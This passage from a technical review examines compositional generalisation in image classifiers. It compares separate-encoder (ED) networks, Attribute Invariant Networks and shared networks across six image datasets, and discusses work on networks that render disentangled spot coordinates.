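A more direct way to find out which pairs of attributes are difficult is to withhold combinations of only two attributes, train a network to predict just those two, and repeat this for every pair. Camposampiero and colleagues did this on five of the image sets, removing about 10% of the combinations each time and using five random seeds. But the number of networks grows with the square of the number of attributes, and Shapes3D alone has ten pairs. Orthotopic evaluation covers all the attributes with one training run for each network and each value of $c$.

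The shared networks included established convolutional designs (ResNet, DenseNet and WideResNet), a newer convolutional design (ConvNeXt) and two image transformers (ViT and Swin). The simplest was a multilayer perceptron, which has no convolutions. An ED network consisted of one ResNet-18 for each attribute. The table gives exact-match accuracy on the withheld combinations, averaged over pairs and seeds.

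| Image set | Pairs | ED | Shared ResNet-18 | Best shared network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 1 | 84.25% | 0.00% | 17.77% (ResNet-152) |
| I-RAVEN | 3 | 100.00% | 37.67% | 68.78% (ConvNeXt-small) |
| Cars3D | 3 | 73.38% | 52.31% | 61.07% (DenseNet-161) |
| MPI3D | 10 | 64.68% | 45.53% | 50.28% (DenseNet-161) |
| Shapes3D | 10 | 96.92% | 90.03% | 93.82% (ConvNeXt-base) |

ED came first on all five image sets. Its three-point lead on Shapes3D is no larger than the uncertainty in the scores, but its leads on the other four sets are substantial. The shared networks had learned their training data. On every image set but Cars3D, nearly all those trained from scratch classified new pictures of familiar combinations almost perfectly.

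The dSprites result is the most extreme and also the least representative. Most shared networks scored exactly 0%, so they got the shape or the size wrong in every test picture, just as a network that had memorised a list of combinations would. But this test covered only one pair of attributes, shape and size, which was hard on every image set that has both. On the other image sets, easier pairs raise the average. Camposampiero and colleagues suggest that shape and size may be one of the interactive pairs that Montero and colleagues described.

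ED was better on almost every pair, so its advantage did not depend on a few attributes. It averaged 100% on I-RAVEN, so it succeeded on every pair there, even shape-size. It was less reliable on dSprites, where its mean over five runs was 84.25% with a standard error of 15.69 points. With that mean, a standard error this large is possible only if four runs were nearly perfect and one scored about 20%. A shared network occasionally found a partial solution. One of the five ResNet-50 runs reached about 54%, and the other four scored zero.

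### All attributes at once

The orthotopic tests are harder than the pair tests. They withhold about four times as much of the data, and a network has to get three to six attributes right instead of two. Scores at $c = 1$ were on average 11.6 points lower, although accuracy on familiar combinations was about the same. The designs ranked in broadly the same order in both kinds of test.

The table compares the strictest compositional test, $c = 1$, with the most lenient, in which every test image matches a training image in all attributes but one. "Best shared" is the highest-scoring shared network for each image set and test. Each score is a mean over three seeds.

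| Image set | c = 1: ED | c = 1: shared ResNet-18 | c = 1: best shared | Highest c | Highest c: ED | Highest c: best shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 61.3% | 21.4% | 56.1% | 3 | 97.2% | 100.0% |
| Shapes3D | 96.1% | 85.5% | 88.5% | 4 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| MPI3D | 70.8% | 41.6% | 57.9% | 5 | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| CLEVR | 54.0% | 24.7% | 39.4% | 3 | 94.7% | 88.0% |
| I-RAVEN | 76.1% | 11.3% | 44.9% | 2 | 96.2% | 63.8% |
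| Cars3D | 46.7% | 33.9% | 40.4% | 2 | 71.3% | 61.3% |

At $c = 1$, ED was ahead on all six image sets, but the size of its lead depends on the comparison. Camposampiero and colleagues report an average lead of 21.38 points over ConvNeXt, which they call the strongest baseline, but do not state which values of $c$ the average covers. In their full results at $c = 1$, ED leads the ConvNeXt family by about 26 points, the shared ResNet-18 from which it is built by 31, and the best shared network on each image set by 13. The last comparison favours the shared design, because the best network is chosen after seeing the test results and no single shared network was best on every set. ResNet-152 had the highest average of any shared network, at about 44%, against 67% for ED.

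The differences would look smaller if accuracy were measured per attribute. If errors on MPI3D were independent and equally common on all six attributes, ED's 70.8% would correspond to about 94% accuracy per attribute, and the shared ResNet-18's 41.6% to about 86%. On I-RAVEN, which has three attributes, the same calculation gives 91% for ED and 48% for the shared network, so the shared network did lose most of its ability to recognise the attributes there.

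Madan and colleagues had found that separate networks did as well as shared ones or slightly worse on familiar combinations. ED shows no sign of this disadvantage. On Cars3D, the only image set where familiar combinations were difficult, it scored 94.6% on them at $c = 1$, compared with 92.9% for the shared ResNet-18.

Separating the encoders does not solve the problem, however. At $c = 1$, ED still misclassified at least one attribute in nearly half the test images in CLEVR and more than half of those in Cars3D. Camposampiero and colleagues conclude that disentangled representations are hard to learn even with labels for every attribute and an architecture designed to encourage disentanglement.

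At $c = 0$ every design failed, including ED, and all scores were 0.00% except one of 0.01%. This is expected, since every test image has at least one value that never occurs in training.

### Where the lead narrows

ED's smallest lead over the best shared network at $c = 1$ was on dSprites, where it averaged 61.31% and DenseNet-121 averaged 56.13%. ED's standard error was only 0.61 points, but DenseNet-121's was 13.45 points across three runs. An error that large means that at least one of the three runs scored about 70% or more, well above ED's average. The two larger DenseNets averaged only about 36%. A shared network can evidently learn a solution that works on these combinations, but training does not reliably produce one.

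As the test combinations became more similar to the training ones, the shared networks caught up with ED on dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D. At $c = 2$ on dSprites, ED scored 99.6% and DenseNet-121 99.9%. At $c = 3$ several shared networks were slightly ahead of ED. On Shapes3D almost every convolutional network trained from scratch scored above 99% from $c = 2$ upwards, so ED had almost no room to do better. This fits the idea that shared networks often entangle a few attributes and succeed as long as training includes the combinations of those attributes.

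It does not fit the other image sets as well. On I-RAVEN at $c = 2$, every pair of values occurs in training, yet the best shared network scored 63.8%, against 96.2% for ED. Some shared networks scored 0% there even on their training images, so those runs had failed. ED also clearly outperformed the shared networks on CLEVR and Cars3D. Shared networks sometimes do poorly when one new attribute value is added to a pair from training.

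MPI3D breaks the expected pattern in another way, because its scores do not rise steadily with $c$. The second column of the table gives the share of combinations left for training, calculated from the published thresholds.

| c | Combinations in training | ED | DenseNet-161 | Shared ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 70.8% | 57.9% | 41.6% |
| 2 | 63% | 66.8% | 58.5% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 74% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 95.0% |
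| 4 | 59% | 75.1% | 71.7% | 65.5% |
| 5 | 71% | 97.1% | 97.9% | 96.0% |

Camposampiero and colleagues attribute the effect of $c$ entirely to the similarity between training and test images, arguing that the size and variety of the training set stay fixed, but on MPI3D both vary considerably. Scores are near-perfect only at $c = 3$ and $c = 5$, the two levels with the most combinations in training, and the drop at $c = 4$ coincides with a drop in the training share from 74% to 59%. The share doesn't explain everything, since ED did slightly worse at $c = 2$ than at $c = 1$ despite having more combinations. The thresholds also change which values count as high, and some values may be harder than others. The comparison between designs is safer than the comparison between levels, because all the networks had the same split at each level.

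ED also outperformed shared networks when the labels were noisy and incomplete. In another version of MPI3D, Camposampiero and colleagues gave 10% of the training images two random labels and removed the labels for colour and one arm angle, so these attributes varied without the network having to predict them. At $c = 1$, ED scored 71.1% and a shared ResNet-50 scored 38.1%. At $c = 3$, the scores were 83.2% and 75.2%, so the gap again narrowed as the test became easier.

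### Pretraining, longer training and the choice of checkpoint

Pretraining shared networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, made them do worse, although the features they learned from it might have been expected to help. Camposampiero and colleagues tested ResNet-101, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 with and without pretraining, and at $c = 1$ the pretrained version did worse in all 18 comparisons. For ResNet-101, the average over the six image sets fell from 41.5% without pretraining to 22.8% with it.

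On Cars3D, the pretrained networks did poorly partly because they had difficulty learning even the familiar combinations, on which they scored only 55% to 69%. On the other five image sets they scored at least 97% on familiar combinations and still did worse on new ones. The reason is unclear. ImageNet's everyday photographs have little in common with small drawings of squares and hearts, and features that suit the photographs may not represent shape and size separately. The result covers only three older networks and one collection of photographs. When Uselis and colleagues tested newer pretrained encoders on dSprites and MPI3D, those with more linearly structured codes were more accurate on held-out combinations, so some kinds of pretraining may be more useful than others.

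Longer training did not help either. Some networks trained on small mathematical tasks fit the training data early and begin to generalise only much later, which is called *grokking*. To test for this, Camposampiero and colleagues trained a shared ResNet-101 for up to 240 times the usual number of steps on pairs of attributes from dSprites, I-RAVEN and Cars3D. On Cars3D this meant 60,000 passes through the data instead of 250. The networks either settled on an imperfect solution or became unstable, and some lost accuracy even on familiar combinations.

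Sakai and colleagues gained accuracy from longer training, but the two findings need not conflict, because the first extra passes may help while later ones add nothing further. The unstable runs are also weak evidence of what a longer but stable run would achieve. The experiment makes it less likely that shared networks simply needed more training, but it cannot rule this out with only two seeds and one architecture.

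The scores also depend on which version of a network is kept from training. Camposampiero and colleagues kept the version that did best on a held-out tenth of the training images, all of them familiar combinations. In the pair tests, that version was on average 9.26 points less accurate on the test set than the most accurate version from any point in training. Choosing the version by its accuracy on one combination withheld from training left a gap of 9.97 points.

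Accuracy on one missing combination is a poor predictor of accuracy on a missing region. At $c = 1$ on dSprites, the shared ResNet-18 classified the single withheld combination perfectly but scored 21% on the test set. The shortfall of 9 to 10 points is an average over all the networks, so it is unclear whether a better way of choosing would help the shared networks or ED more.

### Size, readout and other differences

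ED differs from a shared ResNet-18 in size as well as in the separation of its weights. It uses one complete network per attribute, so it has three to six times as many weights. In slides about the work, Camposampiero and colleagues describe such networks as very inefficient in their use of parameters.

Network size is unlikely to explain ED's lead. A ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million weights, so an ED network for I-RAVEN or Cars3D, which uses three of them, has about 34 million. The shared ResNet-101 has 43.5 million, yet at $c = 1$ it scored 34.1% on I-RAVEN against ED's 76.1%, and 35.0% on Cars3D against 46.7%. Even on MPI3D, which has six attributes, ED is smaller than ConvNeXt-base, which has close to 90 million weights and scored 39.3% there against ED's 70.8%. Moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 raised the average score of the shared networks by only about 7 points. These comparisons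 are not exact controls, because the networks also differ in depth or design, but they are consistent with the controls of Madan and colleagues, in which widening the shared network did not close the gap.

The way ED turns its code into an answer, its *readout*, is a more serious complication. An ordinary head has a learned set of weights for each possible value. ED instead compares the output of each encoder with a fixed list of vectors, one for each value, and picks the most similar. The vectors come from *fractional power encoding*, which starts from a random vector $z$ and gives value number $i$ the vector

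$$z_i = F^{-1}\big((Fz)^{\alpha i}\big)$$

where $F$ is the Fourier transform, the power applies to each number separately, and $\alpha$ sets the spacing between values. Raising the numbers to a power rotates their phases. If the phases of $Fz$ follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the similarity between the vectors for values $i$ and $j$ is approximately

$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2 \alpha^2 (i-j)^2\right)$$

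Neighbouring values therefore have similar vectors, and distant values have nearly unrelated ones. Camposampiero and colleagues choose a small spread of phases for attributes with a natural order, such as size, and a large spread for those without, such as car type. This builds in the knowledge that size 3 is closer to size 4 than to size 6, which an ordinary head would have to learn from examples. It did not help with extrapolation. ED still scored zero at $c = 0$, even though the list contains a vector for every value, including those absent from training.

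To measure the effect of the encoded readout, Camposampiero and colleagues also trained ED with ordinary linear heads, using five seeds. The two versions differed only marginally on most image sets, but the encoded readout was clearly better on dSprites and slightly worse on MPI3D. It therefore cannot explain ED's lead on MPI3D, and it probably explains little of the lead on most of the other image sets. On dSprites it may matter more than the separate encoders, at least in the comparison with DenseNet-121, where ED led by only 5 points.

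Smaller design choices can also matter. When Camposampiero and colleagues replaced the activation function in their shared networks with PReLU, which has a learned slope for negative inputs, ResNet-18 gained 20.9 points on the I-RAVEN pair tests and ResNet-50 gained 31.5. The change slightly lowered the average for ConvNeXt. The ResNets inside ED also differ from the standard design. They apply a tanh function before the last layer, put an early pooling step before batch normalisation instead of after it, and take a single input channel for black-and-white images.

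Even with PReLU, the shared ResNet-18 would reach only about 59% on the I-RAVEN pairs, where ED scored 100%, so no single adjustment of this kind closes the gap there. But the comparison does not include a shared ResNet-18 with the same readout, activation and pooling order as ED. Comparing that network with ED would show how much of the 31-point difference at $c = 1$ comes from separating the weights.

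## Sharing most of the weights: Attribute Invariant Networks

ED needs a complete network for each attribute, so its size grows in proportion to the number of attributes. Camposampiero and colleagues designed Attribute Invariant Networks (AINs) to keep most of ED's accuracy on unseen combinations while staying close to the size of one shared network. Each attribute has its own first layer and its own head, and all attributes share the weights in between. With a ResNet-18 at $c = 1$, the strict test of disentanglement, AINs recovered about four fifths of ED's average lead over the shared network, though none of it on Shapes3D. An AIN has fewer weights than ED but needs as much computation.

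### One image through the network

For attribute $i$, an AIN computes its scores in three stages:

$$f_i = g_i \circ m \circ h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is a small encoder with private weights $\theta_i$, $m$ is the large common network, and $g_i$ is the head for that attribute.

Suppose the network has to name the shape, colour and size of a small red cube. The picture goes to three encoders, each a copy of ResNet-18's first convolutional layer with its own weights. In a standard ResNet-18, that layer has 64 filters, each covering a patch of 7 × 7 pixels, and produces 64 maps of where the filters respond. Because the encoders have different weights, they produce three different sets of maps, $q_{\text{shape}}$, $q_{\text{colour}}$ and $q_{\text{size}}$.

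In the diagram in Camposampiero and colleagues' slides, the network then joins these sets along a new dimension and passes them through the shared layers, which process each set separately, much as they would process three different pictures. The output is three codes, $z_{\text{shape}}$, $z_{\text{colour}}$ and $z_{\text{size}}$, and each attribute's head receives only the code for that attribute.

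The attributes therefore share weights but not features. Nothing the network computes to predict shape is used to predict colour, whereas in an ordinary shared network both output heads take the same representation as input. The Split networks of Madan and colleagues share weights and features in their early layers and neither in their later ones.

The common network has to process the three sets of maps differently, since it must extract shape from one and colour from another. The modules of D'Amario and colleagues received an explicit signal, the list $\gamma_k$, but the common network in an AIN receives only the maps. The single private layer covers 7 × 7 pixels at a time, so it cannot determine the size or shape of most objects, though it could remove some colour information, for instance by weighting red, green and blue equally. Much of its contribution may therefore be to mark which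 attribute the common network should extract. This is an inference from the architecture, as Camposampiero and colleagues did not analyse what the encoders learned.

### Attribute invariance

The design takes its name from a property that an ideal classifier would have. Let $\mathfrak{G}_j$ be the group of transformations that change attribute $j$ of a picture and leave the others alone, such as recolouring the object. The scores for attribute $i$ are *attribute invariant* if

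$$f_i(\mathfrak{g} \cdot x) = f_i(x) \quad \text{for every } \mathfrak{g} \in \mathfrak{G}_j \text{ with } j \neq i$$

In words, recolouring or resizing an object does not change its shape scores at all.

A network with this property would handle every unseen combination of familiar values, provided it classified its training pictures correctly. In the nine-cell grid, for example, red cubes are missing. Recolouring a green cube produces a red cube without changing the shape scores, so the network still calls it a cube. Reshaping a red sphere also produces a red cube, without changing the colour scores, so the network still calls it red.

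Camposampiero and colleagues describe attribute invariance as a necessary precondition for compositional generalisation. It is sufficient but not strictly necessary, because the shape scores could change a little with colour as long as the correct shape still scored highest.

They compare it to the way convolutional networks handle shifts. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so moving an object moves the layer's response without otherwise changing it, except for effects from the image edges and the filters' step size. This is true whatever weights the layer has learned. If a network's output doesn't change when a picture is shifted, and it classifies the original correctly, it will also classify the shifted versions correctly without needing them in training. The analogy describes the aim of an AIN better than its structure, because whether colour affects its shape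 scores depends on the weights it learns.

### Where the training signal comes from

What the structure does ensure is that no encoder receives a gradient from another attribute's loss. For two different attributes $i$ and $j$, the theorem of Camposampiero and colleagues states that

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} L(y_j, f_j(x)) = 0$$

where $y_j$ is the correct value of attribute $j$. The proof takes two lines. By the chain rule,

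$$\nabla_{\theta_i} L(y_j, f_j(x)) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_j} \, \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial z_j} \, \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial q_j} \, \frac{\partial q_j}{\partial \theta_i}$$

and the last factor is zero, because $q_j = h_j(x; \theta_j)$ does not contain $\theta_i$.

The gradient is still zero if a transformation changes attribute $j$ in the picture, because the argument holds for any input picture. Another part of the theorem is that an encoder's gradient from its own loss changes when its own attribute changes. The proof of this part rests on the claim that a new label must produce a new gradient. That is usually true, but it fails, for example, when the encoder's output has no effect on the loss for either picture.

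The shape scores can still depend on colour. The theorem limits which labels can train the shape encoder, but the encoder receives the whole picture and can use anything in it that lowers the shape loss.

In the nine-cell grid, for example, suppose some training pictures are so blurred that the outline gives no information. On these, a network that ignores colour can at best give each shape a probability of one third, for a loss of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. But no red object in training is a cube. A network that uses colour can rule out one shape for each picture and give the other two a probability of one half, which lowers the loss to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The shape loss therefore trains the shape encoder to pass on colour. As the theorem requires, the colour loss contributes nothing to this, but recolouring a blurred object now changes its shape scores. In the test, the network would give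 a blurred red cube a probability close to zero of being a cube. The splits with missing corners create a similar correlation between attributes.

The theorem covers only the colour loss when the colour changes and the shape loss when the shape changes. To establish invariance, it would have to cover what happens to the shape scores when the colour changes.

The proof also applies to any weights that serve a single attribute, including those in ED, the private branches of the Split networks and the heads of an ordinary shared network. Those heads receive no gradient from other attributes' losses, but the shared network still fails on many new combinations.

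After the first training step, colour labels can also influence the shape encoder indirectly. The shape encoder's gradient contains the factor $\partial z / \partial q$, which depends on the weights of the common network, and the colour loss helps to train those weights. This cannot happen in ED, because its networks share no weights.

The case for AINs therefore has to rest on their test results.

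### Accuracy at c = 1

The main comparison has three designs, all based on ResNet-18. Each score in the table is the mean exact-match accuracy over three seeds.

| Image set | Attributes to predict | Shared | AIN | ED | AIN's gain over shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 4 | 21.43% | 61.43% | 61.31% | +40.00 |
| Shapes3D | 5 | 85.47% | 85.26% | 96.09% | −0.21 |
| MPI3D | 6 | 41.59% | 54.02% | 70.76% | +12.43 |
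| CLEVR | 4 | 24.68% | 54.30% | 53.98% | +29.62 |
| I-RAVEN | 3 | 11.30% | 66.23% | 76.12% | +54.93 |
| Cars3D | 3 | 33.90% | 43.90% | 46.70% | +10.00 |

Camposampiero and colleagues report an average gain of 23.43 points over the shared network. That figure matches the average for the five image sets other than CLEVR, and including CLEVR raises it only slightly, to 24.46 points. The variation between image sets matters more. I-RAVEN and dSprites account for about two thirds of the total gain, while Shapes3D shows a small loss that is well within the uncertainty of the scores.

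The AIN did as well as ED on dSprites and CLEVR and slightly worse on Cars3D. It was 10 points behind on I-RAVEN, 11 on Shapes3D and 17 on MPI3D. Across all six datasets, the shared network averaged 36.4%, the AIN 60.9% and ED 67.5%.

The AIN's estimated accuracy per attribute, again assuming independent errors, was about 90% on MPI3D, midway between the shared network and ED. On I-RAVEN it was about 87%, close to ED's 91% and far above the shared network's 48%. The private first layers thus improved per-attribute accuracy greatly on I-RAVEN and modestly on MPI3D.

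Choosing a different shared architecture sometimes helped more than turning ResNet-18 into an AIN. The best shared network scored 88.5% on Shapes3D and 57.9% on MPI3D, both higher than the AIN's scores. On MPI3D, even DenseNet-121, which has only about 8 million weights, matched the AIN with 54.9%. An AIN based on DenseNet might have done better than one based on ResNet-18, but Camposampiero and colleagues did not test one.

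It is unclear why the AIN gained nothing on Shapes3D. Three of the five attributes are the colours of the floor, the wall and the object, and a private first layer applies the same filters across the whole image, so it cannot pick out the floor and ignore the wall. This may be part of the reason, but the same limitation applies on dSprites, where the AIN matched ED even though two of the four attributes are horizontal and vertical position.

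ED is an AIN in which every layer is private, so making more layers private might close the remaining gap between the two. Camposampiero and colleagues used one private layer because preliminary experiments suggested that this was the fewest that would help. Unlike Madan and colleagues, who compared networks that split at different depths, they did not report how accuracy changes as more layers become private. They also gave no scores for AINs on familiar combinations, so their results do not show whether an AIN loses accuracy on them.

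Camposampiero and colleagues do not state whether their AINs use the same readout as ED, which compares each code with a fixed list of vectors. That readout helped on dSprites. If the AINs use it, some of their 40-point gain on dSprites could come from the readout; otherwise, the AIN matched ED there without it.

### Sharing weights and sharing features

These results also bear on why separate encoders generalise better. A shared encoder could generalise worse because the losses require conflicting changes to its weights, or because every head receives the same code and can learn to rely on the other attributes.

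An AIN removes the common code but leaves most of the competition for weights, because all the losses still train its large network. It recovered all of ED's lead over the shared network on dSprites and CLEVR, 85% of it on I-RAVEN and 78% on Cars3D. An AIN should have recovered little of that lead if competition for weights were the main problem, so the common code seems to have been the larger problem on those four datasets. Madan and colleagues similarly found that shared networks still did worse than separate ones when the shared networks learned the two tasks one after the other.

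On MPI3D, however, the AIN recovered only 43% of ED's lead, and on Shapes3D it recovered none. The scores fit two explanations: competition for weights may matter more on these datasets, or the common network may have been unable to keep the attributes apart after only one private layer.

An AIN also produces a separate code for each attribute. With six attributes, its codes contain six times as many numbers as a shared network's, and it does several times as much computation for each picture. The extra numbers are unlikely to explain the gain, because Madan and colleagues saw no benefit from making a shared network two or four times as wide.

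A cleaner test would use a network with no private encoders. It would process each picture once per attribute, with an added signal indicating which attribute to predict. All the weights except the heads would be shared, but each attribute would have its own features. If this network did as well as an AIN, the private encoders would matter only because they indicate which attribute to predict.

### Noisy and missing labels

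Camposampiero and colleagues also tested an AIN on the version of MPI3D with some random labels and none for colour or one arm angle, which leaves four attributes to predict. The percentages of test images with all four correct were:

| Level | ED | AIN | ResNet-50 (shared) | ConvNeXt-small (shared) | Swin-tiny (shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| c = 1 | 71.1 | 46.8 | 38.1 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
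| c = 2 | 67.6 | 67.6 | 57.8 | 40.1 | 45.6 |
| c = 3 | 83.2 | 83.7 | 75.2 | 46.9 | 49.0 |

The AIN scored 8 to 10 points higher than the shared ResNet-50 at every level above zero. Its lead at $c = 1$ was almost the same with clean labels (54.0% against 45.5%), so the benefit of private first layers does not seem to depend on perfect labels.

Removing labels tests invariance in a case the theorem does not cover. Colour still varies in the pictures, but there is no colour loss and no colour encoder. The shape encoder can learn to ignore colour only from pictures of the same shape in several colours. The AIN and ED still did better than the shared networks, so their advantage does not require a separate encoder for every factor that varies.

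At $c = 1$ the AIN was 24 points behind ED, compared with 17 points with clean labels. At $c = 2$ and $c = 3$ the two were practically equal. This would make sense if the AIN still entangled some of the attributes, because a partly entangled code can succeed once training includes more of the combinations. But the evidence for this is limited, because the results have no error bars and ED did worse at $c = 2$ than at $c = 1$, even though $c = 1$ is the harder test. ED had shown the same reversal on the original MPI3D.

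The table also does not show how much the noise itself reduced accuracy. ED scored 71.1% at $c = 1$ here and 70.8% with clean labels, but it predicted four attributes here instead of six, which makes a high exact-match score easier. The other four networks scored between 5 and 8 points lower than with clean labels despite the easier task. Unlike the main experiment, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the private layers, because it lacks a shared ResNet-18.

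### The cost in weights

Camposampiero and colleagues report that the parameter overhead, meaning the weights added to the shared network, rises from 300% to 600% for ED and from 6.4% to 16% for AINs as the number of attributes increases from three to six.

The figures for ED look like total size instead of overhead. ED has a complete network for each attribute, so its total size is 300% of the shared network's for three attributes and 600% for six. Its overhead is 200% for three and 500% for six. The paper's abstract compares 600% with 16%, which is ED's total against the AIN's overhead. For six attributes, the totals are 600% and 116%, so the AIN is about a fifth of ED's size.

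The figures for AINs are harder to explain. For colour pictures, the first layer of a standard ResNet-18 has 7 × 7 × 3 × 64 = 9,408 weights, less than 0.1% of the network's roughly 11 million. Three attributes need two extra copies of this layer, which would add only about 0.2% to the total, and six attributes need five, which would add about 0.4%. The heads add no extra weights, because the shared network also has one for each attribute.

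The reported range fits a constant addition of 3.2% for each attribute after the first, since 2 × 3.2 = 6.4 and 5 × 3.2 = 16. But 3.2% of a ResNet-18 is about 360,000 weights, or 38 copies of its first layer. Camposampiero and colleagues do not state what the percentages include, so the private part may contain more than the first convolutional layer, or the researchers may have calculated the percentages differently. Either way, an AIN is much smaller than ED. The table uses the higher reported figures.

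| Design | Weights, 3 attributes | Weights, 6 attributes | Computation per picture, 3 attributes | Computation per picture, 6 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ResNet-18 | 11 million | 11 million | 1 | 1 |
| AIN | 12 million | 13 million | 3 | 6 |
| ED | 34 million | 67 million | 3 | 6 |

At four bytes per weight, storing the six-attribute version takes about 50 megabytes for the AIN and 270 for ED. The difference is small for a modern graphics card but could matter on a phone or a camera, and it grows with the number of attributes. With 100 attributes, each adding 3.2%, an AIN would have about 47 million weights and ED more than a billion.

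### The cost in computation

An AIN's large shared network runs once per attribute on every picture, because its input differs for each attribute. ED runs the same number of networks of the same size, so sharing the weights leaves the number of multiplications practically unchanged. A graphics card can process an AIN's inputs together as one larger batch, which may save time.

Training memory does not shrink in proportion to the weights either. Training has to store the intermediate results of every pass through the network to calculate the gradients, and an AIN produces as many of these as ED. In image networks, these results often take up more memory than the weights.

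Camposampiero and colleagues call AINs *Pareto-optimal*, which means that no other network in the comparison had both fewer weights and higher accuracy. If the comparison used computation instead of weights, ED would be the better choice on average, because it is more accurate than an AIN and needs no more computation.

The extra computation raises the question of whether a shared network with the same budget would catch up. By standard counts, ResNet-101 needs about four times as much computation per picture as ResNet-18, and ResNet-152 about six times. ResNet-101 is therefore at least as costly to run as an AIN with three or four attributes, and ResNet-152 as one with five or six. On that basis, the AIN was ahead on all six image sets at $c = 1$:

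| Image set | AIN | Shared network of equal or greater cost |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 61.4% | 21.3% (ResNet-101) |
| Shapes3D | 85.3% | 74.5% (ResNet-152) |
| MPI3D | 54.0% | 45.9% (ResNet-152) |
| CLEVR | 54.3% | 36.0% (ResNet-101) |
| I-RAVEN | 66.2% | 34.1% (ResNet-101) |
| Cars3D | 43.9% | 35.0% (ResNet-101) |

Running a network once per attribute was therefore a better use of computation than making a shared ResNet deeper. However, the margin on Shapes3D is weak evidence for AINs, because the deeper ResNets did worse there than the ordinary shared ResNet-18.

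Narrower separate networks might save both weights and computation, since halving the width of every convolutional layer cuts both to about a quarter. Six separate ResNet-18s, each about 41% of the usual width, would together need roughly the same weights and computation as one full-width ResNet-18. Madan and colleagues found that narrow separate networks kept their advantage with two tasks. Camposampiero and colleagues did not test a narrow version of ED, so it is unknown whether the advantage would hold with six attributes.

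## Networks that fail although their factors are already separated

ED networks and AINs must learn from images how to separate attributes, so when they fail on a new combination, the cause may be that their codes are not separate enough. A more controlled experiment gives a network perfectly separated factors, but the network can still fail. Image generators sometimes mix the factors again in later layers, and a classifier that takes a fixed code as input may tie part of its answer to particular training combinations.

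### Drawing a spot at given coordinates

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, trained small networks to draw a blurred round spot at a given position in a 28 × 28 pixel picture. The two factors are the spot's horizontal position $x$ and vertical position $y$. In one version, the input has 28 numbers for $x$ and another 28 for $y$, and a small peak in each set marks the coordinate. In another, a single number gives each coordinate. No input number depends on both factors, so the input is disentangled by construction and needs no disentanglement score.

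The main network had about 315,000 weights in four layers, which enlarged the input step by step into a picture. Across the training pictures, the spots surrounded a square hole in the middle. Every value of $x$ and every value of $y$ occurred in training, but the combinations inside the hole did not.

The networks largely failed inside the hole. Near its edge, some drew a partly correct spot, because the requested spot overlapped with spots from training. Further in, they drew several spots at once, in the right column or the right row, at positions that had occurred in training. A fully connected network with about 272,000 weights behaved much the same way.

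Liang and colleagues found that the faulty pictures were roughly the sum of two others:

$$D(x, y) \approx D(x, \bar{y}) + D(\bar{x}, y)$$

Here $D$ is the network, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages of the training inputs for each coordinate. The first term retrieves memorised pictures with the right $x$, and the second retrieves those with the right $y$. So the network combines pictures that match in either column or row, but the task requires a spot where the column and row meet.

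The same blending occurred with a single factor. When a network learned to draw a handwritten 4 at different rotations without any examples between 160° and 200°, it drew the missing angles as a faded mixture of the pictures at either end of the gap. Memorising and superposing pictures is therefore not specific to new combinations.

Montero and colleagues got a different result with circles, where an autoencoder could fill a gap in the middle of the picture. The object's size relative to the gap might explain the difference, since Liang's networks also did better where spots overlapped with spots from training, but neither study tested this.

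The task is also harder than classification in one respect. Pixels deep inside the hole are blank in every training picture, so a network can lower its error by always leaving them blank. A classifier does not have this problem with an unseen red cube, because "red" and "cube" are each the correct answer for some training pictures.

### Where the separation disappears

To find out where the factors mix, Liang and colleagues measured how the activity $f$ of each layer changes when $x$ or $y$ changes slightly. With $g_{xy} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}$, and $g_{xx}$ and $g_{yy}$ defined in the same way, their score is

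$$1 - \frac{|g_{xy}|}{|g_{xx}| + |g_{yy}|}$$

The score is 1 if the two changes are at right angles, meaning that a horizontal move and a vertical move affect the layer in unrelated ways. It falls to its minimum of 0.5 if both moves have exactly the same effect.

The score fell gradually from layer to layer, and so did the accuracy of a linear readout of the coordinates. In fully connected networks, the decline was smoother but larger. The layers also distorted the space of positions, most visibly inside the hole.

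A network can draw a spot without losing this separation. A correct picture of a round spot would score about 1, because shifting the spot sideways and shifting it upwards change the pixels in unrelated ways. The training loss does not penalise the network for losing the separation at positions that never occur in training.

### Making each factor visible in the picture

Liang and colleagues found two ways to make the networks generalise. Both lead the network to represent each coordinate as a stripe across the picture, vertical for $x$ and horizontal for $y$, so later layers only have to find where the two stripes cross.

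The first changes the architecture. Each of the 28 values of $x$ and each of the 28 values of $y$ gets its own learned matrix, which has the same size as the picture. The network builds each matrix from a few simple patterns:

$$W_{ij} = \sum_{n=1}^{r} \lambda^{(n)} v_i^{(n)} u_j^{(n)}$$

A stripe needs only one term of this sum, in which one vector is constant along the stripe and the other peaks at the stripe's position. One extra penalty in the loss favours matrices with few large terms (low entropy), and another favours vectors whose entries vary little.

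With private matrices but no penalties, the network had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest in the hole. The entropy penalty reduced the error in the hole only slightly. The variance penalty reduced it a great deal but increased the error on familiar positions. Using both penalties gave the lowest error in the hole and kept the error on familiar positions low. This also worked when the missing region was in a corner, where the network could not interpolate between positions on all sides.

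This shows that giving each factor its own weights, as separate encoders do, does not ensure generalisation. The successful version was also biased towards stripes, which suits this task but gives little guidance on how to represent shape or colour.

As a second remedy, Liang and colleagues added pictures of single stripes to the training data. The input for each stripe gives one coordinate and marks the other as absent. A network trained only on the 56 stripes produced a cross, the sum of two stripes, when given a new pair of coordinates. When the training set also included some ordinary spots from outside the missing region, the network learned to turn crosses into spots, even inside that region.

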